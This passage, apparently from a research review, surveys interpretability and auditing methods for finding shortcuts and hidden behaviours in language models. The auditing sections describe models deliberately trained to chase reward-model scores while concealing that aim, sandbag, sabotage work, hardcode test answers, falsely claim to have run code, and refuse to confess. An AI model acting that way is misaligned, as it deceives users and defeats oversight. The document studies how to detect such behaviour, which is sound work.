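The researchers ran the same procedure on film reviews and found that words such as "superb" and "worst" were strongly associated with the labels. Removing these words barely changed BERT's answers. None of the 13 features with enough examples to test counted as a shortcut, and the average change was below 1 point. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because such words express what the classifier is supposed to detect. But the edits had to keep a negative review negative, presumably by using other negative words. BERT may therefore still have relied on words of this kind, even though it did not depend on particular ones.

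The classifier had to detect toxic language in a dataset of online comments. Removing the features lowered BERT's probability that a comment was toxic by 24 to 67 points. Each figure is an upper limit on a feature's effect, because an edit removed several features at once if they occurred together. Many of the features were mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation, which should not make a comment toxic by themselves. But the largest effect came from insults such as "idiot", which are a good reason to call a comment toxic. The procedure showed that BERT relied on both kinds of feature, but a person still has to decide which kind is spurious.

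A human reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 left the right answer unchanged. Some of the other six changed the meaning slightly, for example by softening "never" to "rarely". One full run on MNLI cost less than $10 in language model fees. Arcuschin and colleagues spent about $5,000 on their seven models and three tasks, or $97 for each effect they found.

### Features and tasks outside the test

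Both methods can test only the features that a language model proposes. A model that reads 30 résumés is unlikely to propose an under-trained token, because such a token would probably not appear in any of them. It may also miss obvious features. In the toxic comments, GPT-4o's rules covered six of the eight groups that human annotators had labelled, but not men or women. Researchers can add their own suggestions, but only for patterns they already suspect.

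The results may also not apply to other tasks. Arcuschin and colleagues found no effect of Spanish on loan decisions by Gemma 3 12B, and no significant effect of formal writing in hiring. They also found no demographic biases that passed the test in loan decisions by Gemma 2 9B, though earlier researchers had reported strong ones in debates and career advice. Even within hiring, every résumé was for the same software engineering job, so the study doesn't show whether the models would also favour women who apply to be nurses.

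## Looking for the pattern inside the model

Examining a model's activations might reveal patterns that nobody thought to test by editing inputs. If a cue changes an answer, some of the numbers the model computes along the way must change too. But every layer produces thousands of these numbers, and few have an obvious meaning.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads one chosen property from the activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model registers that a biography is about a woman. They run the model on biographies labelled by gender, record the activations x at one layer, and fit a list of weights w and a constant c so that

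probability of "woman" = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + c))

matches the labels as closely as possible. Here w · x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction, and the further the activations lie along it, the surer the probe is that the text is about a woman. If the probe also does well on new biographies, the activations contain information about gender.

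Finding information with a probe does not show that the model uses it for a particular decision. The model may use a person's gender to choose pronouns but not to predict their profession. The probe can also learn a shortcut. If all the women in the labelled biographies are nurses, a probe meant to detect gender may detect nursing instead. Someone also has to choose the property and label the examples, so a probe can't find a pattern that nobody suspects.

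### Why single neurons are hard to read

Researchers can also work without labels by picking one neuron (a single number in the activations), collecting the passages where its value is highest, and looking for a common theme. Often there is none, because the neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes as a way for a network to represent more features than it has neurons. The network represents each feature as a direction across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many features.

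A model with two neurons can represent four features in this way:

| Feature of the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| About a woman | 1 | 1 |
| Bible verse | 1 | −1 |
| Date | −1 | 1 |
| Computer code | −1 | −1 |

The two numbers together identify the feature, but neuron 1 is positive for both women and Bible verses. Anyone inspecting only that neuron would see a puzzling mixture, and switching it off would disturb all four features. The arrangement fails when a text about a woman also contains code, because the two features cancel out. It therefore works only when few features are present at once, which is plausible for language because any one passage involves very few of the things a model knows about.

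### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to recover the features from the mixture. It learns from a large number of recorded activations x, without labels:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line turns the activations into a much longer list of feature strengths f. W_enc and b_enc are learned numbers, and σ is a function that, in the simplest version, replaces negative values with zero. The second line rebuilds the activations from the features. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimises

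loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × Σ |fᵢ|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Some versions instead limit the number of active features directly.

For the two-neuron model, the rows of W_enc could be (½, ½), (½, −½), (−½, ½) and (−½, −½), with both b terms zero. A text about a woman has activations (1, 1), which give 1, 0, 0 and −1. σ sets the −1 to zero, so only the first feature is active. Its column in W_dec is (1, 1), so the reconstruction is exact, and the first feature represents only women.

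The features come without names, so people or language models label them by reading the passages that activate each one. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), labelling is the slowest and least reliable stage, and a label that fits one set of texts may not fit another.

### Taking gender out of a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to remove a shortcut from a classifier. They trained the classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels didn't indicate whether the classifier should learn profession or gender.

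Their method first measures how much each feature matters to the classifier's predictions on the training data:

effect of a feature = loss with the feature set to zero − normal loss

They estimated these effects from gradients because running the model again for every feature would take too long. This left 67 features. For each one, they read the passages that activated it most and looked at which words it made more or less likely. They judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, including some that promote words associated with women in biographies of women, and set all 55 to zero. They could then train the edited classifier further on the same biased data.

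They tested each version on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, where 50% means that gender had no influence:

| Version | Accuracy on profession | Match with gender | Accuracy on the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
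| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then trained further | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with the balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The edited classifier almost matched one trained on balanced data, without using any examples of male nurses or female professors. Marks and colleagues tried the same with neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced data to pick the 55 neurons that contributed most to the gender shortcut, removing them worked much less well.

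Marks and colleagues say their method does not require knowing the unwanted signal in advance. But the people who judged the features had built the gender shortcut into the data themselves, so the experiment does not show how well someone who did not know about the shortcut would have done. The experiment also used a tiny model and only two professions. In larger models, a person might have to judge far more than 67 features.

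### Dates, Bible verses and decimals

In 2024, many language models wrote that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. The research organisation Transluce investigated this error in Llama 3.1 8B with a tool that labels neurons automatically and lists the ones that most influenced an answer. The list included neurons tied to dates, including the attacks of September 11, and neurons tied to Bible verses. 9.11 does come after 9.8 when both are read as dates or as chapter and verse. When Transluce switched these neurons off, the model gave the right answer.

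Few people would have guessed that Bible verses could cause bad arithmetic, so this example shows that looking inside a model can suggest causes people might miss. Switching the neurons off is better evidence than their labels because it shows that the neurons contributed to the error, though not how. If a neuron serves several purposes, the Bible verses in its label may not be what mattered here. The dates and verses also explain only part of the error.

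### Race and gender in hiring decisions

When researchers know which pattern worries them, they can look for its direction and neutralise it. Karvonen and Marks did this for models that decide which job applicants to interview, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). With short prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, four open models showed a racial gap of less than 2 percentage points. The gap grew when they added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture to the prompts. With details from Meta's careers pages, Mistral Small 24B favoured Black applicants over white ones by 11 points. All the gaps favoured Black applicants and women, as in the edited applications that Arcuschin and colleagues tested.

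To find the direction for race, Karvonen and Marks subtracted one group's average activations from the other's in a separate, artificial dataset, as with the steering vectors described earlier. They divided each number in the result by its typical spread and scaled the result to a length of 1, which gives u. They then changed the activations x at every token and every layer:

x′ = x − (x · u − b) u

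Here b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If those averages are 3 and 1, b is 2, and each applicant's value along u is changed to 2, whether it was 3.4 or 0.9. The later steps then get no information about race from this direction. Setting the value to zero instead worked in two of the models but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when a résumé gave no name and the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. This test compared the historically Black colleges Howard and Morehouse with Georgetown and Emory. Since the directions came from unrelated data about race, Karvonen and Marks take this result as their best evidence that the models had inferred race from the college, rather than responding to something else such as its prestige.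 After the edit, scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions used to measure general ability, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and by 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B.

Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the applicant's race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either. The method for removing the bias needs a named pattern and examples of both groups, so it does not search for unknown biases.

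### Describing activations in sentences

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a method that needs neither labelled examples nor a dictionary of features. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) credits sparse autoencoders and similar tools with teaching the company a great deal, but adds that "they don't speak for themselves", since someone has to interpret their output. The new method uses English sentences in place of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modified copies of the model. One reads an activation and writes a short description of it. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation:

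loss = average of |activation − activation rebuilt from the description|²

This loss doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the researchers first train both copies on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. After this initial training, the descriptions capture 30–40% of the variation in the activations. Further training raises this to 60–80%.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and descriptions of its activations suggested that it had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language well before the model began writing in it. These descriptions led the researchers to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English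 but the answers had not. Any trace of the original language in a prompt would help predict the language of the answer, so training on this data would encourage the model to look for such traces.

The descriptions also contain false statements. They may name a king who does not appear in the text, though the text is about his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, and check them by other means. One check is to edit a description, convert the original and edited versions back into activations, and add the difference between them to the model's activations. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, altered the rhyme that Opus 4.6 had planned for a poem, but only about half the time.

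In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of an essay's writer, the period of a book or the age of a blogger. Qwen did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself for almost all of 32 ways of asking, so the activations held information that the model did not use when it answered from the text. The researchers also reduced false statements in the descriptions by briefly rewarding true ones near the end of training. Rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague.

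Another of their tests is closer to the search for shortcuts. Qwen saw 30 questions with the right option marked and then one with a wrong option marked. If it got the last one wrong, a second model had to judge from a description whether the mark had caused the error. Scores on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of the changes to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different input. They cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several ways of reading activations, including this one, predicted the effect of prompt edits no better than the transcript alone. Editing the prompt and running the model again is still a more reliable way to find out what an edit would change.

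Related methods answer specific questions about a model's activations or compare two models. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes Activation Oracles, fine-tuned copies of a model that answer questions about activations placed in their prompt. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds that a describer trained for one model also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it. This could help researchers see what the fine-tuning changed.

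### When nobody knows what to look for

An older experiment suggests that explanations of a model are much less useful to someone who does not know what is wrong with it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on a planted signal, either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. Adding the signal to an image made them choose the associated class more than 85% of the time. The researchers then tried three kinds of explanation: heat maps, which mark the pixels that mattered; concept scores, which measure how much a user-chosen concept mattered; and influence rankings, which list the training images that mattered most.

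On images with a tag, the heat maps marked the tag, but they also tended to mark it for classifiers that did not rely on it. On images without the tag, the heat maps gave no clear sign of a problem, and the concept scores showed nothing unless someone thought to test the concept of a tag. All the heat-map methods and the concept scores did poorly at detecting the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how strongly they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings for classifiers that relied on a planted signal:

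| Participants saw | Not told about possible signals | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| Influence rankings | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people more cautious, but only those who had concept scores and knew what to look for rejected the faulty classifier. Influence rankings lowered the rating of a sound classifier to 3 as well, so some of the caution was unrelated to the fault.

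*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure, which compares the explanations of faulty and sound models, and reaches the more hopeful conclusion that some explanation methods may be able to reveal unknown signals. But a developer with only one model would have no sound copy to compare it with. Both studies predate the work on sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders described above. Adebayo and colleagues worked only with images, and they cite a study of text by Bastings and colleagues in which success depended on the task and the kind of signal.

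The experiment with professors and nurses was easier in an important respect, because the cue appeared throughout the training data that Marks and colleagues used to select their 67 features. They would not have selected a feature for a rare string unless the string appeared in that data.

### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are meant to find features that nobody specified in advance, so it matters whether the model actually uses the features they find. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers built from a set of 3,200 known features. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the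 recovered features were among the most common ones. If this holds for real models, an autoencoder is likely to miss a pattern that depends on a rare feature.

No list of true features exists for real models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with versions whose learning they had partly restricted. In the most successful version, each feature's direction started at random and had to stay close to where it began. This version scored about as well as a normal autoencoder on how easily a language model could describe the features (0.87 against 0.90), how well single features identified a topic (0.69 against 0.72), and how well researchers could edit one fact about a subject without changing others (0.73 against 0.72).

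The requirement that features stay "close" to their random starting directions was loose, though. The cosine between a feature's direction and its starting point had to stay at 0.8 or more, which still allows a cosine of 0.6 with almost any other direction that training pushes it towards. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B, the model they used, typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the explained variation fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one type of autoencoder, and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to 0.6 in another. One topic score stayed at 0.70, which suggests that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a topic by luck. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders, not a verdict on autoencoders themselves.

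Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined the standard tests. One of them is an automated version of the experiment with professors and nurses. It trains biased classifiers, removes the features most associated with the unwanted attribute, and measures how much of the bias disappears. When the test removed 500 features, autoencoders scored worse the longer they trained. When it removed ten, this still happened for two of the four autoencoders. Chanin recommends dropping the test. This does not undermine the original result, because Marks and colleagues read the features themselves and measured accuracy on people of both genders in both professions. But a higher score on the automated test is no reason to expect an autoencoder to be better at finding shortcuts. Even the most reliable test in the comparison, which checks features against 113 labelled datasets,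 had trouble ranking similar autoencoders.

A feature with a clear label can also fail to activate on text that fits the label. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested this by having a language model write new passages similar to those that activated a feature, then checking whether the feature activated on them too. Of 1,347 features that were easy to interpret, 82 (6%) activated on half of the new passages or fewer, but the study had already excluded 79% of the features sampled, mostly because they were too rare or did not activate on shortened passages. One known cause is that a specific feature, such as one for algebra, can activate in place of a general one, such as one for mathematics. An inactive gender feature is therefore weak evidence that gender did not affect an answer.

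Defenders reply that critics often test autoencoders on tasks for which simpler tools exist. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies and found that the usefulness of autoencoders depends heavily on the task and the alternative method. In one comparison of ways to make a model answer in a chosen language, editing the activations directly scored 84.5, while editing autoencoder features scored 42.3. But a developer who wants to change the language already knows what to look for. The survey, citing Peng and colleagues (2025), notes that a set of reusable features can still help people explore a model without a particular target in mind. Researchers are also still developing the method. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* includes a new variant and calls sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool".

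The defence is reasonable, but it supports only a more limited use of the method. Researchers can use an autoencoder to find a possible shortcut that nobody had thought of, which they then have to confirm with other evidence. Failing to find one doesn't show that the model has no shortcuts, because the autoencoder may have missed the relevant feature.

### From a feature to an unintended cause

Finding a feature that responds to gender does not show that it affects the model's decisions. To test that, researchers change the feature and see whether the answer changes. With a sparse autoencoder, they have to keep the part of the activations that it failed to reconstruct, which accounted for 1–15% of the variation in the experiment with professors and nurses. If they replace x with the reconstruction x̂, that part disappears too, and the answer may change for that reason alone. Lamsiyah and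 colleagues recommend adding only the difference that the edit makes:

x′ = x + W_dec (f′ − f)

where f′ is the list of features after the edit.

Even a careful edit can mislead researchers about what a model normally uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which a direction combined two parts. One part tracked a concept but had no influence on the output, while the other could influence the output but was normally inactive. Editing along the combined direction changed the answer through a route that the model did not ordinarily use. An edit can also miss information that the model does use. If a model represents gender in two places, removing one may change nothing, although the model normally uses both.

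Once an edit shows that a feature drives an answer, researchers still have to work out what the feature represents. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical model that translates into Spanish, where "doctor" needs a masculine or feminine article. In its training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron makes the model choose the masculine article. If the neuron responds to doctors, the model is using profession to predict gender, but if it responds to men, the model is following Spanish grammar. The training sentences can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers need to test the neuron on sentences about female doctors and about men in other jobs.

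Whether the influence is unintended depends on the task. Marks and colleagues could call 55 features irrelevant because they wanted to classify professions. A classifier meant to pick the right pronoun would need many of the same features. Similarly, the neurons that made Llama treat 9.11 as larger than 9.8 may be the ones it needs to tell which of two dates is later, so switching them off permanently could fix the first error but cause mistakes with dates.

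## Blind audits of models with a planted behaviour

The researchers who removed the gender shortcut from the profession classifier had put it there themselves. In a blind audit, which is a harder test, one group trains a model to have an unwanted behaviour and a second group tries to find it without knowing what it is. Because the first group knows the answer, it can tell whether the auditors missed something, which nobody can do when auditors find nothing in an ordinary model.

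### Anthropic's 2025 game

Anthropic ran a well-known test of this kind in 2025. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers taught a version of Claude a set of 52 invented facts about which answers reward models score highly. Among them were the claims that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish, and code that names variables in a style Python programmers normally avoid. The researchers then trained Claude to seek high scores from reward models at the expense of users, and to hide this aim if asked. Each resulting habit might look as harmless as ChatGPT's goblins, but the auditors had to find the aim behind them.

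Three of the four teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the planted aim. The fourth could only send the model messages, and failed despite a lot of effort. One technique that worked was to have the model write the user's next message, because it had been trained to hide the aim only when writing as the assistant. Researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which revealed features that were active when the model pursued the aim, even in answers to innocent questions.

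The result doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because the successful teams had both. The data also made the biases unusually easy to find, because the model had learned them from documents that described them outright. A search for "chocolate" could lead to an explanation of the bias. The web pages from which a model learns to expect "she" after "nurse" contain no such explanation.

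Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt Anthropic's model from Llama 3.3 70B. When Anthropic's model was made to write the user's message, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the biases, but almost none did with the rebuilt model. One autoencoder feature was active when the rebuilt model added a country's population in brackets, used needless decimals or recommended a film, all of which were planted biases. In the original Llama, the same feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text, so an auditor might well have ignored it. The researchers already knew the biases when they noticed the feature, and they are unsure whether it would have helped an auditing team.

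### AuditBench

An AI agent can play such a game repeatedly, starting afresh each time, whereas human auditors know the answer after playing once. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent found the hidden aim in 13% of its runs, and in 42% of attempts when a program combined the findings of many runs. If the runs were independent and someone could recognise the right answer, four runs would be enough to find it 43% of the time. Many runs therefore probably failed in the same way, or the right answer was overlooked among the others. Anthropic found that the agent tended to fixate on an early guess in single runs. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, which may have raised its scores.

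Testing on one model with one planted behaviour can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some flatter the user or invent citations about AI safety. Others show their behaviour only in certain situations. For example, some criticise AI regulation when a specific law comes up, and some give nothing but praise to researchers at Anthropic. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger version of the training. Before this training, models that had learned from documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those that had learned from conversations confessed on 9%. After the stronger version, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

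The auditing agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It then submitted ten guesses, and succeeded if another model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. It audited each model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool. Three of the tools change how the agent gets text from the model. One has the model continue plain text outside the chat format, another has it write the user's next message, and the third has it continue an answer whose first words the agent chose. In the automated versions, a second model writes many varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results.

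| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing a plain text, automated | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, automated | 53.2% |
| Continuing a chosen opening, automated | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools, operated by the agent itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

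The test is generous because it allows ten guesses. An agent that always submitted the same ten would score 36% if they covered five of the 14 behaviours. The differences between tools are therefore more informative than the scores.

Success rates also varied widely between models. On models that had learned from documents, automated text continuation succeeded in 83–87% of runs, probably because it prompted them to produce more text like those documents. But on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average success rate was 22.2%. Tools that read or change a model's activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training.

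### Good evidence that the agent did not use

Some tools produced useful evidence but did not help the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One reason is that the agent underused them. It never tried plain text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When the agent had to operate the tool itself, it succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviours that the automated version reliably exposed.

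Other tools distracted the auditing agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. The summaries helped them notice models that defer to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but made them worse at noticing models that withhold information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60). Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they did not have, which the agents then investigated.

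The agent also misread good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returns the answers the tests expect. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The autoencoder was more helpful with a model that criticises AI regulation. It found features related to AI governance, and the agent succeeded in eight of 16 runs instead of one. With either of two automated prompting tools, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16. The researchers had used this model, along with 11 others, to develop their tools, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the autoencoder would work on a new model.

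A tool's poor score may come from how researchers built it. *AuditBench* found that steering towards honesty was harmful, but *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a new version on the models that had learned from documents. With the new version, the agent succeeded in about 83–91% of runs, compared with 42–44% without steering. Automated text continuation works about as well and doesn't require access to the activations.

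### Comparing a model with its original

Programmers can review an update without rereading the whole program because, as Anthropic points out, "diff" tools show which lines have changed. Researchers can similarly compare a fine-tuned model with the model it came from, if they have both.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run both models on ordinary web text and compare the scores that they give each possible next token v:

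difference(v) = score of v in the fine-tuned model − score of v in the original

Suppose fine-tuning on documents about baking raises the score of "cake" after "The weather today is" from −4 to −1, while "sunny" stays at 8. A token whose score is s higher than another's is eˢ times as likely, so "sunny" goes from about 160,000 times as likely as "cake" to about 8,000 times. Someone who reads sampled answers would almost never see the change, but the increase of 3 stands out in the scores. The method lists the tokens with the largest increases at each position in the text, then counts how often each one appears.

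In models with planted biases, a single pass of the method found words related to more than a third of the biases, without any hint about what to look for. Kocher and colleagues also examined a model that had learned false claims about baking cakes and code comments. A version of the method that sorts the words into groups found both topics. It also found a group made up almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which nobody had meant to teach the model. They came from the headings of the training documents.

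Related methods can recover more than single words. One method, from *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026), amplifies the difference in scores while the model writes, and recovers planted facts with their exact names and numbers. A language model can also read both models' answers and describe how they differ. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), an improved version of this method did about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders.

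*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports results on the AuditBench models. One method takes the difference between the weights of the audited model and the original, and keeps only its strongest component. It did much better than earlier methods on models that had learned their planted behaviour from documents, but hardly improved on the baseline for models that had learned it from conversations. A second method, which compares output scores, performed as well as the first. It also worked without the original model, using a model with a safety instruction in its prompt as the reference instead.

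### From planted patterns to natural ones

Researchers usually plant a behaviour at the end of training, using a small set of examples that all demonstrate it. Kocher and colleagues cite an argument by Minder and colleagues that such models are unrealistically easy to audit, and that researchers should mix unrelated text into the training data. *Diff Mining* beat Minder and colleagues' method at every mixture tested, but even the most diluted mixture had only two parts ordinary text to one part planted text. By comparison, sentences that link nurses to "she" are a tiny fraction of a web corpus.

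When a pattern comes from pretraining, auditors also lack a version of the model without it to use for comparison. Comparing an assistant with its pretrained version can reveal what post-training added, such as the goblins. But if both versions link nurses to "she" equally strongly, the comparison won't show it. The model from before pretraining is no help either, because its weights are random. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) proposes building a reference by fine-tuning a harmless model to match the suspect one, then looking for prompts on which their activations still differ. This method suits behaviours that appear only under narrow conditions. If a pattern affects ordinary text, the fine-tuning would probably copy it into the reference too.

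Auditors in these games also know roughly what they are looking for, which is one behaviour that someone can describe in a sentence. A real model has many oddities, which can hide a serious one. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested an audit on five models, three of which sabotaged work at Anthropic and made no special effort to hide it. A human auditor working with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three. The agent had flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but this evidence was lost when scores were averaged over about 2,100 conversations, many of which contained other, vaguer misbehaviour.

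Planted behaviours may instead be harder to find than accidental ones, because researchers train the models to hide them. Nothing in web text trains a model to hide, for example, that it associates a surname with a city. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models, two of which had been trained to underperform on some tests. The auditors at first classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. Taylor and colleagues note that models trained directly to underperform may be harder to detect than models that do so by accident.

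This advantage is probably small, because training against confession mainly defeats methods that get the model to talk about itself, and models rarely mention a natural shortcut anyway. In AuditBench, the models that learned from conversations confessed on only 9% of prompts even before they were trained not to confess. They are also the better comparison for natural patterns, since they learned from examples of the behaviour rather than descriptions of it. The low success rates of audits on these models are therefore a better guide than the 58% at the top of the table.

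In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant certain behaviours that no efficient test can detect. The proof requires that person to design the behaviour around a secret key. Ordinary training has no such key, and it keeps a spurious correlation because the correlation helps to predict many ordinary texts, which auditors can also examine. The proof therefore doesn't cover accidental patterns, which could be easy or hard to find for other reasons.

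### Audits of released models

The most direct evidence comes from audits that found patterns nobody had planted. In a test, one of Anthropic's agents, which holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, found seven of ten planted behaviours. Anthropic then used it on Claude 4, where it found a drift towards spiritual themes that the company calls a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. A person still had to review the many conversations the agent marked as possibly worrying.

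In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) searched six open-weight models for single prompts that set off unexpected behaviour, and catalogued more than 1,300 patterns. Some patterns appeared in 1% of answers to a prompt, and others appeared consistently. In one of the milder cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat in Russian. Anthropic traced similar behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 to faulty training data, but Chowdhury and colleagues don't yet know the cause in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They mostly searched for broad kinds of misconduct, such as harmful advice and false claims about what the model has done, so their search was unlikely to find something like a slight preference for one pronoun. Nobody knows how many patterns it missed.

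One of their findings was that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it could not run. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used this to test a method that needs neither the original model nor the prompts that trigger a behaviour. They briefly train a model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but update only a small random share of the trainable parameters. A model that already behaves this way in some situations should pick it up more easily. They measure

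recovery = score with a share of the parameters trained / score with all of them trained

where the score is how strongly the model shows the behaviour afterwards. With 5% of the parameters, recovery was 0.64 for false claims about running code. It was 0.00 for lashing out at the user and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the earlier search had failed to find in Qwen. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from their original, although its examples were only related to the planted behaviours and did not match them exactly.

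Kane and colleagues knew what to expect in each case, and they did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. An auditor would also have to name a behaviour before writing examples of it. Safety training could also explain the comparison within Qwen, since it may make a model slower to learn to abuse users or recommend drugs than to make a false claim about code. This objection applies less to a test on Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress after several rounds of conversation. The model needed fewer parameters to learn to express distress immediately than to learn two harmless habits, answering in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence.
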